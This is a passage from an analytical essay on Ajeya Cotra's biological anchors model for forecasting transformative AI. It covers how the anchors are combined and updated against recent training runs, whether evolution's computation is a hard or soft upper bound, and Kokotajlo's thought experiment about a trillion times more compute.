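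The running total passes 50 per cent halfway through the medium-horizon anchor's share, so the median of the combined distribution is roughly that anchor's own median, 3 × 10^34 FLOP, though not exactly, because the distributions overlap. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and that keeping only the medium-horizon one would barely change the forecast. This is true of the middle of the forecast, but the other anchors largely determine how much probability goes to very low and very high requirements. The low end matters more than the median to someone worried about TAI arriving soon.

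The median is also less secure than this cancellation suggests. If a forecaster keeps a 90 per cent probability that the evolution anchor's compute or less would be enough, but gives only one-third to the long-horizon anchor's compute or less, which Cotra considered defensible, evolution's share rises to 57 per cent. The median then moves from the medium-horizon estimate to the evolution estimate, which is several orders of magnitude higher. Cotra acknowledged that dividing probability among the anchors depended more on intuition than judging whether evolution's computation would be enough. The six anchors are also not independent, because five of them use the same estimate of the brain's speed, and an error in it would skew all five in the same direction.

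### Averaging the anchors or multiplying them

David Roodman, who reviewed the work in April 2020, objected to averaging at all. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* quotes his view that the anchors are uncertain measurements of the same quantity. The standard way to combine such measurements is to multiply the distributions at each point and rescale the result so that it adds up to one. If two bell curves of equal width on a logarithmic scale are centred on 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, averaging them keeps both peaks, while multiplying them gives a single, narrower peak at about 3 × 10^34, where both curves are low. Roodman recognised that this looks odd, but the peak is the least unlikely value if both measurements are informative.

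Commenters replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses. The first affordable transformative model can't need both short and long training examples, so it makes no sense to look for a value on which the two anchors agree. This reply seems right about the mathematics, because a value between two rival estimates can be unlikely under both.

Roodman's broader suggestion still holds, though. He wanted forecasters to ask how best to reconcile the anchors, and he favoured a single model with two levels of training. One level sets a network's parameters, as learning does within a lifetime. The other searches for better designs, as AI researchers do and as evolution did. Cotra's case for medium horizons already partly reconciles the anchors, since it starts from the long horizons that evolution suggests and shortens them to account for the methods available to developers.

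### Compute that companies could already afford

Before combining the anchors, Cotra removed some of the probability they gave to small amounts of compute. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar with about 10^23 FLOP in 2019, at a cost of about $1 million, and nothing transformative had come of it. She therefore reduced the probability of every requirement below 10^23 FLOP to zero and left everything above 10^27 alone. In between, the share of the probability that she kept was

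(log₁₀ x − 23) / 4.

She kept a quarter of the original probability on a requirement of 10^24 FLOP, half on 10^25 and three-quarters on 10^26, then rescaled each distribution to add up to one again. The procedure removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime distribution and moved its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. It removed about 10 per cent of the short-horizon distribution and less than 5 per cent of each of the others.

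An anchor that loses probability this way should also lose weight, because it assigned substantial probability to something that apparently isn't true. If it keeps 70 per cent of its distribution, its weight should shrink by a factor of about 1.4 relative to an anchor that keeps all of its distribution. Cotra made this adjustment by judgement and included it in the 5 per cent weight she gave the lifetime anchor. She describes the adjustment as almost a factor of two, which is more than a 30 per cent loss would justify, but the discrepancy hardly matters because the weight is so small.

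The reasoning behind the update is that someone would already have taken such a profitable opportunity. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have cost around $10 billion at the price Cotra had assumed, about 10^17 FLOP per dollar. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she decided that a dollar had bought nearly ten times more compute than that, which lowers the cost to about $1 billion, an amount several companies could have paid. If that run would have produced a transformative model, investors had enormously undervalued AI companies. The economic value that AI added each year would also have had to jump from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions, with nothing in between. Cotra didn't think markets were always efficient or technology always progressed smoothly, but she expected to see more signs of such an opportunity if it existed.

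But nobody had tried a run of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP by 2020, so the only evidence was that companies didn't expect one to be profitable. Within five years, developers were using more than a thousand times GPT-3's compute because they had come to believe it was worth the money. Companies in 2020 had apparently missed a good deal of value in the range where Cotra relied on their judgement.

Her definition of R also assumes that researchers have suitable data and environments, and a few years to work out how to use them. Without these, a company might fail to profit from an amount of compute that would otherwise be enough, even if it had the money. She also chose the endpoints of 10^23 and 10^27 rather than measuring them. Still, the update removed little probability, and developers have since trained models throughout that range, which is much better evidence than guesses about why they hadn't.

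### Repeating the update with recent models

The same update is now possible with much larger runs. The largest known run, from mid-2025, used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table converts this into effective compute relative to 2020 at three rates of algorithmic progress. The results are the author's calculations, not published estimates. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the first rate as Cotra's original assumption and the second as Epoch AI's measurement. The third rate, sixfold, is a faster estimate.

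| Algorithmic gain per year | Gain over five years | Equivalent with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 4-fold | 2 × 10^27 |
| 3-fold | 240-fold | 1 × 10^29 |
| 6-fold | 7,800-fold | 4 × 10^30 |

If the models of mid-2025 are not transformative, R is probably higher than these amounts. At the threefold rate, this excludes more than half of the lifetime distribution, even after Cotra's own update, and the lower part of the short-horizon distribution. At the sixfold rate, it excludes nearly half of the short-horizon distribution. The medium-horizon anchor loses only its lower tail, because its median is still almost four orders of magnitude higher, and the long-horizon and evolution anchors barely change. Some developer may well have trained a model with 10^27 FLOP by the middle of 2026. At the sixfold rate, that would be equivalent to about 5 × 10^31 FLOP in 2020, above the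 short-horizon median.

As a rough illustration, suppose the evidence rules out the lifetime anchor and removes half the probability on the short-horizon anchor. Of the original 100 percentage points, 85 remain. After rescaling, the short-horizon anchor has 12 per cent, the medium-horizon anchor has 35 and the long-horizon anchor has 18. The probability that R is beyond every anchor rises from 10 to 12 per cent. The median stays within the medium-horizon estimate but moves from its middle to about its upper quartile. So each generation of models that falls short should raise our estimate of R, although the expected date can still move closer if effective compute is growing faster than the forecaster assumed.

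Cotra shifted her own weights the other way in 2022. She had originally assumed that a transformative model would do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially in science. She came to think that automating most machine learning research and engineering would be enough, since the resulting systems could speed up progress towards automating the rest. Such a model could work mostly on problems like those it was trained on, so it might not need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person does. That need had been her main reason for expecting long training examples.

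In 2022 she therefore gave more weight to short horizons and added an anchor called "GPT-N", for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Its horizon is about one second, compared with a middle value of 32 seconds for the original short-horizon anchor. With that horizon, the central values in her training formula give about 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP. The largest runs of mid-2025 had nearly reached that figure if algorithms improved sixfold a year, so this estimate is among the first that can be tested against present models.

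*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the shortest horizon is already ruled out because models can do tasks that take people hours, and we still don't have AGI. This confuses METR's time horizon, which measures task length by how long people take, with Cotra's horizon length, which concerns the length of training examples. Models that can do long tasks after training mostly on short examples are evidence for the short-horizon anchor. The better argument against it is that developers may have used nearly as much effective compute as it requires without reaching AGI.

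### Have recent models really fallen short?

Cotra associated transformative AI with roughly tenfold faster economic growth, from about 3 per cent a year to about 30. Nothing like that has happened. But the definition concerns what many copies of a model would do, and companies need time to install the hardware and reorganise their work around them, so we can't conclude from growth figures in the first year or so that a model lacks the ability. Cotra's later standard is whether a model could automate most AI research, and growth figures are even less useful for judging that.

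Judgements about what models can't do also go out of date quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes a forecast that METR's time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of staying below about 15. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Anthropic had released that model only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The forecaster didn't take the estimate literally, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they take people. Even so, someone who had judged the models of late 2025 to be far from automating research would have had good reason to reconsider a few months later.

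A disappointing model also shows only what its developer achieved with a given amount of compute, whereas R is a minimum. Different data or a better final stage of training might have produced a better model with the same compute, so setting the probability of everything below 10^29 or 4 × 10^30 FLOP to exactly zero would be a mistake. Cotra's gradual scale suits the new update better than a sharp cut-off.

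The conversion to 2020 algorithms is at least as doubtful. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress on a fixed test. Cotra thought this might exaggerate progress towards a transformative model, because researchers can optimise directly for the test. A transformative task might also require separate advances in several abilities. But *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports later research in which the measured rate varied tenfold between tasks and was faster on hard ones. At Cotra's original rate, the largest run of mid-2025 is equivalent to only 2 × 10^27 FLOP, barely beyond the point where her 2020 update stopped. If algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, the equivalent is 2,000 times larger.

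There may be no correct conversion, because the calculation assumes that someone using 2020 algorithms could have matched a recent model with enough compute. That assumption is reasonable for improvements that reduce the compute needed for the same kind of training, but much less clearly reasonable for the methods behind reasoning models, which may have produced abilities that larger versions of GPT-3 would never have acquired. The update is therefore strongest against the lifetime anchor, whose central estimate is below the threshold at both the threefold and sixfold rates. The update against the short-horizon anchor ranges from slight to severe, depending on a rate of progress that nobody has measured for the relevant task.

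### Testing the method on abilities that machines already have

Cotra set her weights by judging how plausible each anchor was. A Bayesian forecaster would then multiply each weight by how well the anchor accounts for known results. Cotra did this informally when she counted the lack of models that quickly learn new video games as evidence against the genome anchor. Her only explicit numerical update was the one on affordable compute, which used only the absence of transformative AI. Critics argue that she should also have tested the method on abilities that machines had already acquired, and that testing it on machine vision would have shown that it greatly overestimates the compute needed.

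Suppose, as a rough estimate, that the visual system performs a tenth of the brain's computation, or 10^14 FLOP/s, and that an artificial version needs ten times more. Cotra's formula gives such a network about 3 × 10^13 parameters and 10^14 training examples. With a horizon of one second, training would take about 10^29 FLOP. Yet by 2015, image classifiers trained with roughly 10^19 FLOP were matching people on the best-known photo-labelling test. If the method overestimates by anything close to ten orders of magnitude here, the anchors that predict lower compute requirements deserve much more weight.

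A defender can reply that labelling photographs is a small part of what the visual system does. People also judge depth, track moving objects, find their way through rooms and recognise a new kind of object after seeing it once. A classifier that does none of this isn't a fair match for a tenth of the brain. I find this reply convincing enough that I wouldn't treat the ten orders of magnitude as a direct measure of the error.

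 It also weakens the method, because a defender who can always redefine the matching natural ability can explain away almost any result.

Cotra ran into this difficulty herself. Her framework compared models with animals by size, but it made no definite predictions about what a model of a given size could do. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, she asked "How good at coding would a mouse be" if people had bred it for that over millennia. She had therefore not followed particular capabilities closely. When progress on several benchmarks was faster than forecasters had predicted, she took it as a reason to expect TAI sooner, but didn't know how much weight to give it.

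Another defence is that the method gives consistent answers. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a dialogue in which Open Philanthropy's side claims that the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have pointed to around 2050. Yudkowsky's side answers that somebody will still be publishing estimates of 30 years when transformative AI is really two years away. Consistency has some value, since a method whose forecast moved back a year every year would be useless. But it tests only the forecast date, and many sets of weights could produce the same date.

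A fairer test would cover many tasks. For each one, researchers would compare the compute a machine needed to match people with the formula's prediction for the relevant part of the brain. If the ratio between the two were fairly stable across tasks, they could use it to correct the estimates of R. If it varied by ten orders of magnitude, researchers would have little reason to trust the weights.

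In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting limits on when TAI might arrive. The vision example does little to weaken that use if the method overestimates the compute needed, since an overestimate can still serve as an upper limit. It casts more doubt on the 25 per cent weight that Cotra gave to the two anchors with the lowest compute estimates. That weight may have been much too low.

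## Treating evolution's computation as a soft or a hard upper bound

An upper bound on training compute can be useful even if it is a million times too high. Of the six biological anchors, evolution is the obvious one to use as an upper bound, because the computation animals performed over evolutionary history did produce human intelligence. A forecaster can treat that total as a hard bound and give no probability to higher requirements, or treat it as a soft bound and give them some probability, as Cotra did with 10 per cent.

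### Where 10^41 FLOP comes from

Cotra multiplied a length of time by a population and by a speed. Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dated the first nervous systems to about 600 million years ago, when she took animals to have split from other complex-celled life. She rounded this to 10^16 seconds. For the average ancestor she took a nematode, a tiny worm. The best-studied nematode has about 7,500 synapses, so imitating its nervous system should take around 10^4 FLOP/s. Somewhere between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive at any time, and she used 10^21. The total is

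10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP.

Worms are a reasonable basis for estimating evolution's computation because there are so many of them that they compute about as much as all the large-brained animals together. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10^25. People have been that numerous for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time, whereas tiny animals have probably been abundant throughout.

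A count based on insects gives a higher figure. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, started from 10^19 living insects, gave each one a fruit fly's 10^5 neurons, and multiplied by ten to cover other animals. That makes 10^25 neurons. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s to run, so simulating all these neurons for a billion years would take about 3 × 10^44 FLOP. They deliberately used a high neuron count per insect. Most small insects have only a few thousand neurons, but correcting for that still leaves about 10^43 FLOP.

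Their published range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s is the speed a computer would need to repeat the billion years in one year. Multiplying by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives a total of 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The low end doesn't quite follow from their inputs, because their least demanding neuron model takes about 1 FLOP/s, which would make the minimum 3 × 10^41. The high end assumes that a simulation must reproduce the electrical behaviour of each part of each neuron. Cotra's 10^41 is therefore near the bottom of what one could reasonably estimate for the brains alone.

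If the figure is right, an undirected search using this much computation has produced a human mind at least once. No other anchor has a precedent of this kind. But Cotra's total counts only the computation done by neurons, while evolution also depended on the physical world in which the animals lived, the range of brain designs that selection could try, and possibly a great deal of luck.

### Why Cotra left only 10 per cent above it

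Cotra thought someone could defend a probability of about 25 per cent that R is higher than the evolution anchor predicts. She didn't see how anyone could defend 50 per cent or more, though she said she might be missing an argument.

Her main reason is that machines had matched some evolved abilities, such as recognising objects and controlling movement, with far less computation. AlphaStar's whole training run took 10^23 FLOP, which is less computation than one second of evolution. If machines needed as much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish.

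The comparison has since become more lopsided. At 10^25 FLOP per second of evolution, training Grok 4 took as much compute as 50 seconds of evolution, or about five days if algorithms have improved sixfold a year since 2020. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same comparison with GPT-4 in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft written during a mentorship programme in 2023, and find it troubling. They suspect that FLOP may be the wrong unit for what evolution did, in which case the total would be of little use for estimating the compute needed to train a transformative model.

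If machines simply get more out of each FLOP than evolution did, 10^41 FLOP is an overestimate but still valid as an upper bound. If machine computation and evolution's computation aren't comparable at all, the bound has no basis. The record supports the first reading for abilities that machines have already acquired, but it is much less informative about abilities they lack. If transformative AI requires more than 10^41 FLOP, the reason is presumably one of these missing abilities, such as learning an unfamiliar job as quickly as a person does.

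Cotra's next reason is that engineers could improve on a plain simulation of natural selection. The size of an animal population depends on the available food and space, and a designer who wanted to produce intelligence with little computation would probably simulate far fewer animals. Survival is also a noisy test of ability, because a clever animal can die in a flood. Artificial environments could test the desired behaviour more directly.

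She also doubts that anyone has good grounds for confidence that a training run of 10^41 FLOP would fail. In 2020 that was almost twenty orders of magnitude more compute than anybody could afford. It would allow a model eight orders of magnitude larger than the largest at the time, trained on much more data than existing trends called for. Experts who think machine learning is a dead end rarely have such a large run in mind, so their pessimism doesn't rule out its success. This is a fair reply to a confident sceptic, but it also undermines confidence in success, since nobody has relevant experience. Most of the support for a figure as low as 10 per cent therefore has to come from the other two reasons.

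### What a rerun would have to include

Simulated animals need an environment to perceive and act on. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected that Cotra had left out the compute needed to simulate it, which could be large. Ahuja and Schmidt estimated this compute for two of his examples. A computer that can run the video game Minecraft performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, so running it for 10^16 seconds would add 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A supercomputer that simulates the Earth's atmosphere would add about 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Both are negligible next to 10^41 FLOP.

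These estimates assume that all the animals share one fairly crude environment. If each of the 10^21 worms needed its own environment as detailed as a Minecraft game, the environments would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, tens of millions of times more than the brains. It seems more realistic to assume that the environment gets as much computation as all the neurons together. The total then doubles, which is a third of an order of magnitude, and each square metre of the Earth's surface gets about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. That would probably be plenty for worms, which mostly respond to touch, temperature and chemicals.

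Ahuja and Schmidt tried to work out the simplest environment that could produce intelligence, but gave up after about 15 hours. They didn't know how detailed or how large it would have to be, or which stretches of evolutionary history they could skip. They also noticed that answering these questions would defeat the purpose of the anchor, which is supposed to rest on what evolution actually did rather than on guesses about what might have been enough.

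A more radical version of the objection is that neurons have no special status in evolution. In *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose points out that selection changes DNA, and does so according to how whole organisms fare, so hearts and guts matter as much as brains. A true upper bound would then have to include the molecules. At one FLOP per atom per second, with 10^28 atoms in a person, 10^10 people, and a factor of a million for other life and its surroundings, 10^16 seconds would take 10^60 FLOP. (The post itself gives 10^70, which seems to be a slip.)

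Nobody could perform a computation that large, but it's hard to believe that anyone would need to. Shulman and Bostrom think the environment that most closely copies nature is unlikely to be the best one for evolving intelligence. For example, engineers with electric power don't have to reinvent digestion. Meandering Moose agrees that developers probably won't reach the bound, and argues only that people should be less certain about dates.

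None of these corrections raises the requirement R, since R is the least compute that would work by any method. If rerunning evolution takes 10^60 FLOP, training a large network on ordinary data may still take 10^32. The corrections only change how strongly evolution supports the claim that 10^41 would be enough.

Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's work, raises an objection that seems more serious to me than the missing environment. Evolution searched an enormous variety of brain designs, including some with elaborate feedback connections and some whose structure changes during an animal's life. Lin argues that researchers don't know how to specify that range of designs, let alone search it. This matters because R assumes the algorithms of 2020. A developer with enough compute to repeat all of evolution could still fail if none of the available designs worked. Cotra gives her imagined researchers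 two to five years to find a suitable design, which helps only if that is long enough. Neither Lin nor Ahuja and Schmidt tried to express this difficulty in FLOP, and it may not be possible.

Ege Erdil, another researcher, avoided counting animals by calculating how much computation the Earth's energy supply could have powered. The planet takes in about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and at the temperature of outer space that minimum would allow about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil lowered this figure because the Earth's surface is a hundred times warmer, each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, real systems use far more energy than the physical minimum, and most of the energy did not contribute to evolution. He ended up with 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

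Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the efficiency of a human brain or body, and got 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP. They offer the lower figure as an improved upper bound, but I wouldn't rely on it. A brain uses about 20 watts, so at 10^15 FLOP/s it performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that rate, a billion years of the Earth's energy would yield 2 × 10^47 FLOP, over six orders of magnitude more than either figure. Their calculation must include a large further reduction or an error, so the human conversion rate alone doesn't justify lowering the bound.

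### What observers can infer from their own existence

All of this assumes that repeating evolution would probably produce intelligence again. Shulman and Bostrom point out that our own existence is poor evidence for this because of an observation selection effect. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one in 10^1000, every civilisation that looks into its past will find that intelligence evolved on its planet.

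How much this damages the argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the question with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10; if it lands tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the first ten rooms and have to judge which way the coin landed.

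Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1 per cent would be after tails, so finding yourself in one of those rooms makes heads a hundred times more likely than tails. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours possibilities with more people in them. That favours tails by a hundred to one before you see your room number, so once you see it, the two effects cancel and the odds are even.

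The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be vastly more observers like us. It would outweigh almost any evidence to the contrary. But it also implies that anyone who gives the slightest probability to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it, which many people find hard to accept. On the self-sampling assumption alone, our having evolved is no evidence of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, since all observers would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet. We would then need other evidence, which this selection effect doesn't distort.

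Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve in animals that aren't our ancestors. Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a small worm with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved memory, visual communication and tool use independently. Crows and elephants are also impressively intelligent, and their lines split from ours long ago. We could have existed even if none of these animals had become intelligent, so the fact that they did is evidence that the path from a simple nervous system to a clever animal is probably not extremely hard. But nervous systems themselves may have been a fluke, because all these animals inherited them from the same ancestor. The step from a crow or an elephant to a person may also have been a fluke, because no other living species has taken it.

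Another argument, by the physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson, uses timing to estimate how many hard steps evolution passed, meaning steps that would normally take longer than the planet's lifetime. If people have one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and we only hear about those who succeed, the time left at the end will tend to be about as long as the gap between one hard lock and the next, however hard the locks were. The Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion years of habitability left, so evolution probably passed only a few hard steps. Hanson calculates that with seven such steps, only 21 per cent of planets that evolve intelligence would do so this early. Under the same model, it is very likely that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

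These results can be used to estimate roughly how much extra compute bad luck could require. In the median scenario of Hanson's model of alien civilisations, an expanding civilisation starts on about one planet in 10^20, after about six hard steps. Rerunning evolution separately until it worked would take around 10^20 attempts and 10^61 FLOP. A single longer run would take much less compute, because the chance of completing n hard steps in time t is proportional to t^n while that chance is small. To be 10^20 times more likely to succeed, a run would have to be about 2,000 times longer if there are six steps, or about five million times longer if there are three. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil, who also considered the advantage of long runs, put the correction at no more than six orders of magnitude.

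It could also be zero. The hard steps may have included the origin of life or of complex cells, which developers don't have to repeat. Erdil argues that the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared within the last ten million years, while hard steps should be around 300 million years apart. On that view, perhaps none of the luck involved intelligence. But dating the important abilities so late assumes that everything before them was also easy for engineers, which is doubtful if early neurons have some design feature that nobody has understood.

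### How much evolution wasted

Natural selection did not specifically favor intelligence, and most of evolution's computation went into other things. Immune systems and parasites kept adapting to each other, and the same lethal mutations arose repeatedly. Selection often worked against intelligence, because larger brains use more energy and delay maturity, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from learning. Evolution can also get stuck with a design that only a large change would improve. Shulman and Bostrom expect engineers to avoid much of this, and add that a well-designed test could measure an animal's abilities without simulating its whole life.

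Shulman and Bostrom don't know how much compute that would save, and mention 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Subtracting these from Cotra's total leaves 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP. An H100 performs 10^16 FLOP in ten seconds, so the largest saving can't apply to her figure, although Shulman and Bostrom were subtracting from a range that extends ten orders of magnitude higher. Savings of 5 to 10 orders of magnitude are harder to dismiss, and Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed a simulated evolution that would need about that much less compute than Cotra's anchor.

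Cotra believed in savings of this kind but left her median at 10^41, because she had spent less time on this anchor than on the others and thought she might have undercounted. For ancestors with very few neurons, for instance, simulating the DNA properly might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. She called leaving the estimate alone "an easy fudge". Lowering it by more than three orders of magnitude would also have made the evolution anchor require less compute than the long-horizon anchor, which would be inconsistent because the evolution anchor assumes a less efficient search than the gradient descent used in the long-horizon anchor. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic, thinks evolutionary search is so inefficient that the anchor deserves only 3 per cent of the weight, compared with Cotra's 10 per cent.

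The known waste in evolution's search probably outweighs the omitted computation of the environment, and could outweigh a few orders of magnitude of luck as well. This supports a high probability that 10^41 FLOP would be enough. It can't support certainty, because avoiding waste reduces the compute a working search needs but doesn't help a search that leaves out the right designs.

### How much the choice matters

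About half of Cotra's probability lies below 10^35 FLOP. If a forecaster changes the probability above the evolution anchor from her 10 per cent to some other value T, and leaves the relative weights of the anchors alone, the share below 10^35 becomes

50% × (1 − T) / 0.9.

The last column of the table is for the case where developers later reach the equivalent of 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and still have no transformative model.

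| Treatment | Probability above the anchor | Probability that 10^35 FLOP is enough | Probability above the anchor if 10^35 FLOP falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bound | 0% | 56% | 0% |
| Cotra's soft bound | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| The most she found defensible | about 25% | 42% | 43% |
| A figure she rejected | 50% | 28% | 69% |

Cotra gives a 10 per cent probability that transformative AI would need more computation than evolution used. Lowering this probability to zero, which makes evolution's computation a hard upper bound, raises the chance that 10^35 FLOP is enough by only six percentage points. Many of the judgements behind her weights could change that chance by more. Raising the probability to 50 per cent nearly halves the chance that 10^35 FLOP is enough. Most of the practical disagreement is therefore about whether the probability is small or large, rather than whether it is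 zero.

The last column shows a worse problem with the hard bound. As larger and larger models fall short, a forecaster with a hard bound can only shift probability to the larger anchors that remain, and would still be certain that 10^41 FLOP is enough after every smaller amount had failed. A forecaster with a soft bound would increasingly doubt that compute alone is enough.

"Above the evolution anchor" also means something different from "above 10^41 FLOP". Cotra's evolution anchor is a wide distribution with its median at 10^41 FLOP, so half of its 10 per cent weight lies above that figure. Adding the 10 per cent "none of them" share, for requirements beyond every anchor, gives at least 15 per cent above 10^41 FLOP, before counting the upper end of the long-horizon anchor. Cutting the combined distribution off at exactly 10^41 FLOP therefore removes more probability than dropping only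 the "none of them" share.

A hard bound is a reasonable simplification when the question is about the next few years, since the probability above the bound hardly affects the relative chances of 10^30 and 10^33 FLOP. It is also the right choice for a conditional forecast of how much compute will be needed if some amount up to evolution's is enough. But it is too strong as a statement of what a forecaster believes, because it requires certainty that the neuron count is high enough, that an environment that takes little compute to simulate will do, that luck played little part in evolution, and that the designs of 2020 include one that works.

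A probability of 10 to 25 per cent seems right for a forecaster who takes those doubts seriously but also considers how wasteful evolution was and how much machines have learned with little compute. Defending 50 per cent would require a positive reason to expect failure at every scale up to evolution's, such as evidence that gradient descent can't find a way of learning that evolution found. Ahuja and Schmidt quote Cotra's view that her model isn't useful to someone who thinks success within this range is unlikely.

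### A bound on compute is not a bound on dates

Even with a firm upper bound on R, we wouldn't know when anyone could afford that much computation. Shulman and Bostrom considered mainly hardware. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 performed 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were gaining a factor of ten every 6.7 years, so they concluded that even a century of such progress wouldn't be enough to repeat evolution. Cotra also allowed for better algorithms and much higher spending. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, her model gives the evolution anchor, taken alone, a 50 per cent chance of being affordable by about 2090. The probability then levels off, because she limited how cheap computation and how efficient algorithms could become. So even someone who was certain that 10^41 FLOP would be enough could doubt that anybody will ever pay for it.

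But a very high requirement doesn't mean TAI must come late, because R measures only the compute needed for the brute-force route. Somebody might find a route that needs less while available compute is still far below the bound.

Cotra's dates leave this out, because she assumes that if R is above the evolution anchor, there will be no TAI for the rest of the century. She calls this assumption "somewhat conservative". Since she puts 10 per cent of her probability above the anchor, her probability of TAI by 2100 can't exceed 90 per cent, however far the price of chips falls. If TAI had an even chance of arriving by 2100 some other way in those cases, her total would rise by only five percentage points. For a forecaster who put 50 per cent above the anchor, the total would rise by 25 points.

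## Judging whether a trillion times more compute would be enough

Cotra put about half of her probability on requirements below 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of her estimate for evolution. Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who was researching AI timelines, thought most of it belonged there. He had a list of disagreements with her report, but many of them barely changed the forecast. For example, Cotra didn't expect computation to keep getting cheaper at its historical rate, but assuming it did would move her median date only from just after 2050 to about 2045. His largest disagreement was about how far brute force could go. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), he turned this question into a thought experiment with a single probability as its answer.

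### The Compute Fairy

In a thought experiment set in 2016, a "Compute Fairy" makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match, but doesn't change anyone's ideas. DeepMind and OpenAI each train a model with 10^35 FLOP, instead of the roughly 10^23 used for AlphaStar and GPT-3. Academics who had 10^20 FLOP now have 10^32. How likely is it that transformative AI appears by the end of 2020?

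Kokotajlo meant the answer to the fairy question to stand for the probability that R, with 2020 algorithms, is 10^35 FLOP or less. But David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, commented that people with this much compute would use it to search for better network designs and learning rules as well as to train bigger networks, and might make advances that nobody had made in the real 2020. Cotra gives her imagined researchers a few years to find a suitable design, so R already allows for some of this. Even so, a forecaster's answer to the fairy question should probably be a little higher than their probability that R is 10^35 FLOP or less.

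The blogger nostalgebraist, who reviewed the post, thought its main contribution was to start with an amount of compute and ask what could be done with it. Forecasters tend to imagine a technology and ask how much compute it would take, which assumes that the technology is a sensible use of that much compute. If they start from the compute, they may notice an easier way to get the same result. For instance, someone with 10^41 FLOP would be unlikely to use it all to simulate worms.

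### Five projects

Kokotajlo sketched five projects to help readers imagine what would happen.

| Project | What researchers would build | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | A brain-sized version of AlphaStar that learns 30,000 video games, then text, images and video | About 3 × 10^34 for the games |
| Amp(GPT-7) | A language model with 10^17 parameters, and large organisations made of copies of it | 6 × 10^34 for training, and about as much again for the organisations |
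| Crystal Nights | A simulated planet on which animals evolve intelligence | 10^35 |
| Skunkworks | Software that invents and tests engineering designs | A trillion times more than engineers use now |
| Neuromorph | Simulated brains based on a rough scan of a human one | 10^25 per brain per year, for 10^10 brain-years |

AlphaStar had about 10^8 parameters, a tenth as many as a honeybee has synapses. OmegaStar would have ten million times as many, and would train on each game for as long as AlphaStar trained on StarCraft. Kokotajlo hoped that a network of this size would pick up general skills, since that would be easier than learning 30,000 games separately.

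Amp(GPT-7) starts with a very large language model. Its users write a library of prompts for small jobs, such as breaking a question into parts or choosing the best of several plans. Bigger routines call smaller ones, building up to an organisation of calls that can pursue a goal and keep notes. Researchers then run 50,000 of these organisations for about three subjective years each, copy and vary the most successful, and repeat this for 50,000 generations. A commenter found that Kokotajlo had overestimated the compute needed to run the model by a factor of three. Correcting this lowers the estimate for this stage from 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP to 5 × 10^34. But Kokotajlo had also counted each call as a single token. At 1,000 tokens a call, the total would be 5 × 10^37 FLOP, so researchers would have to run far fewer organisations or run each for much less time.

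He included Crystal Nights for readers who think that neural networks lack some essential ingredient, which researchers would have to find by brute-force search. It would have to use a million times less compute than Cotra's figure for evolution. He suggested starting with large-brained land animals, letting them grow bigger brains without using more energy, and scattering the landscape with machines that dispense food to any animal that solves a puzzle. Neuromorph is another brute-force search. Researchers would fill in the unknown details of a brain scan at random, run the result for a simulated year, and keep adjusting the wiring and the rules for neurons until something intelligent emerged. The evolving organisations in Amp(GPT-7) also search, but only for better ways to use an already trained model.

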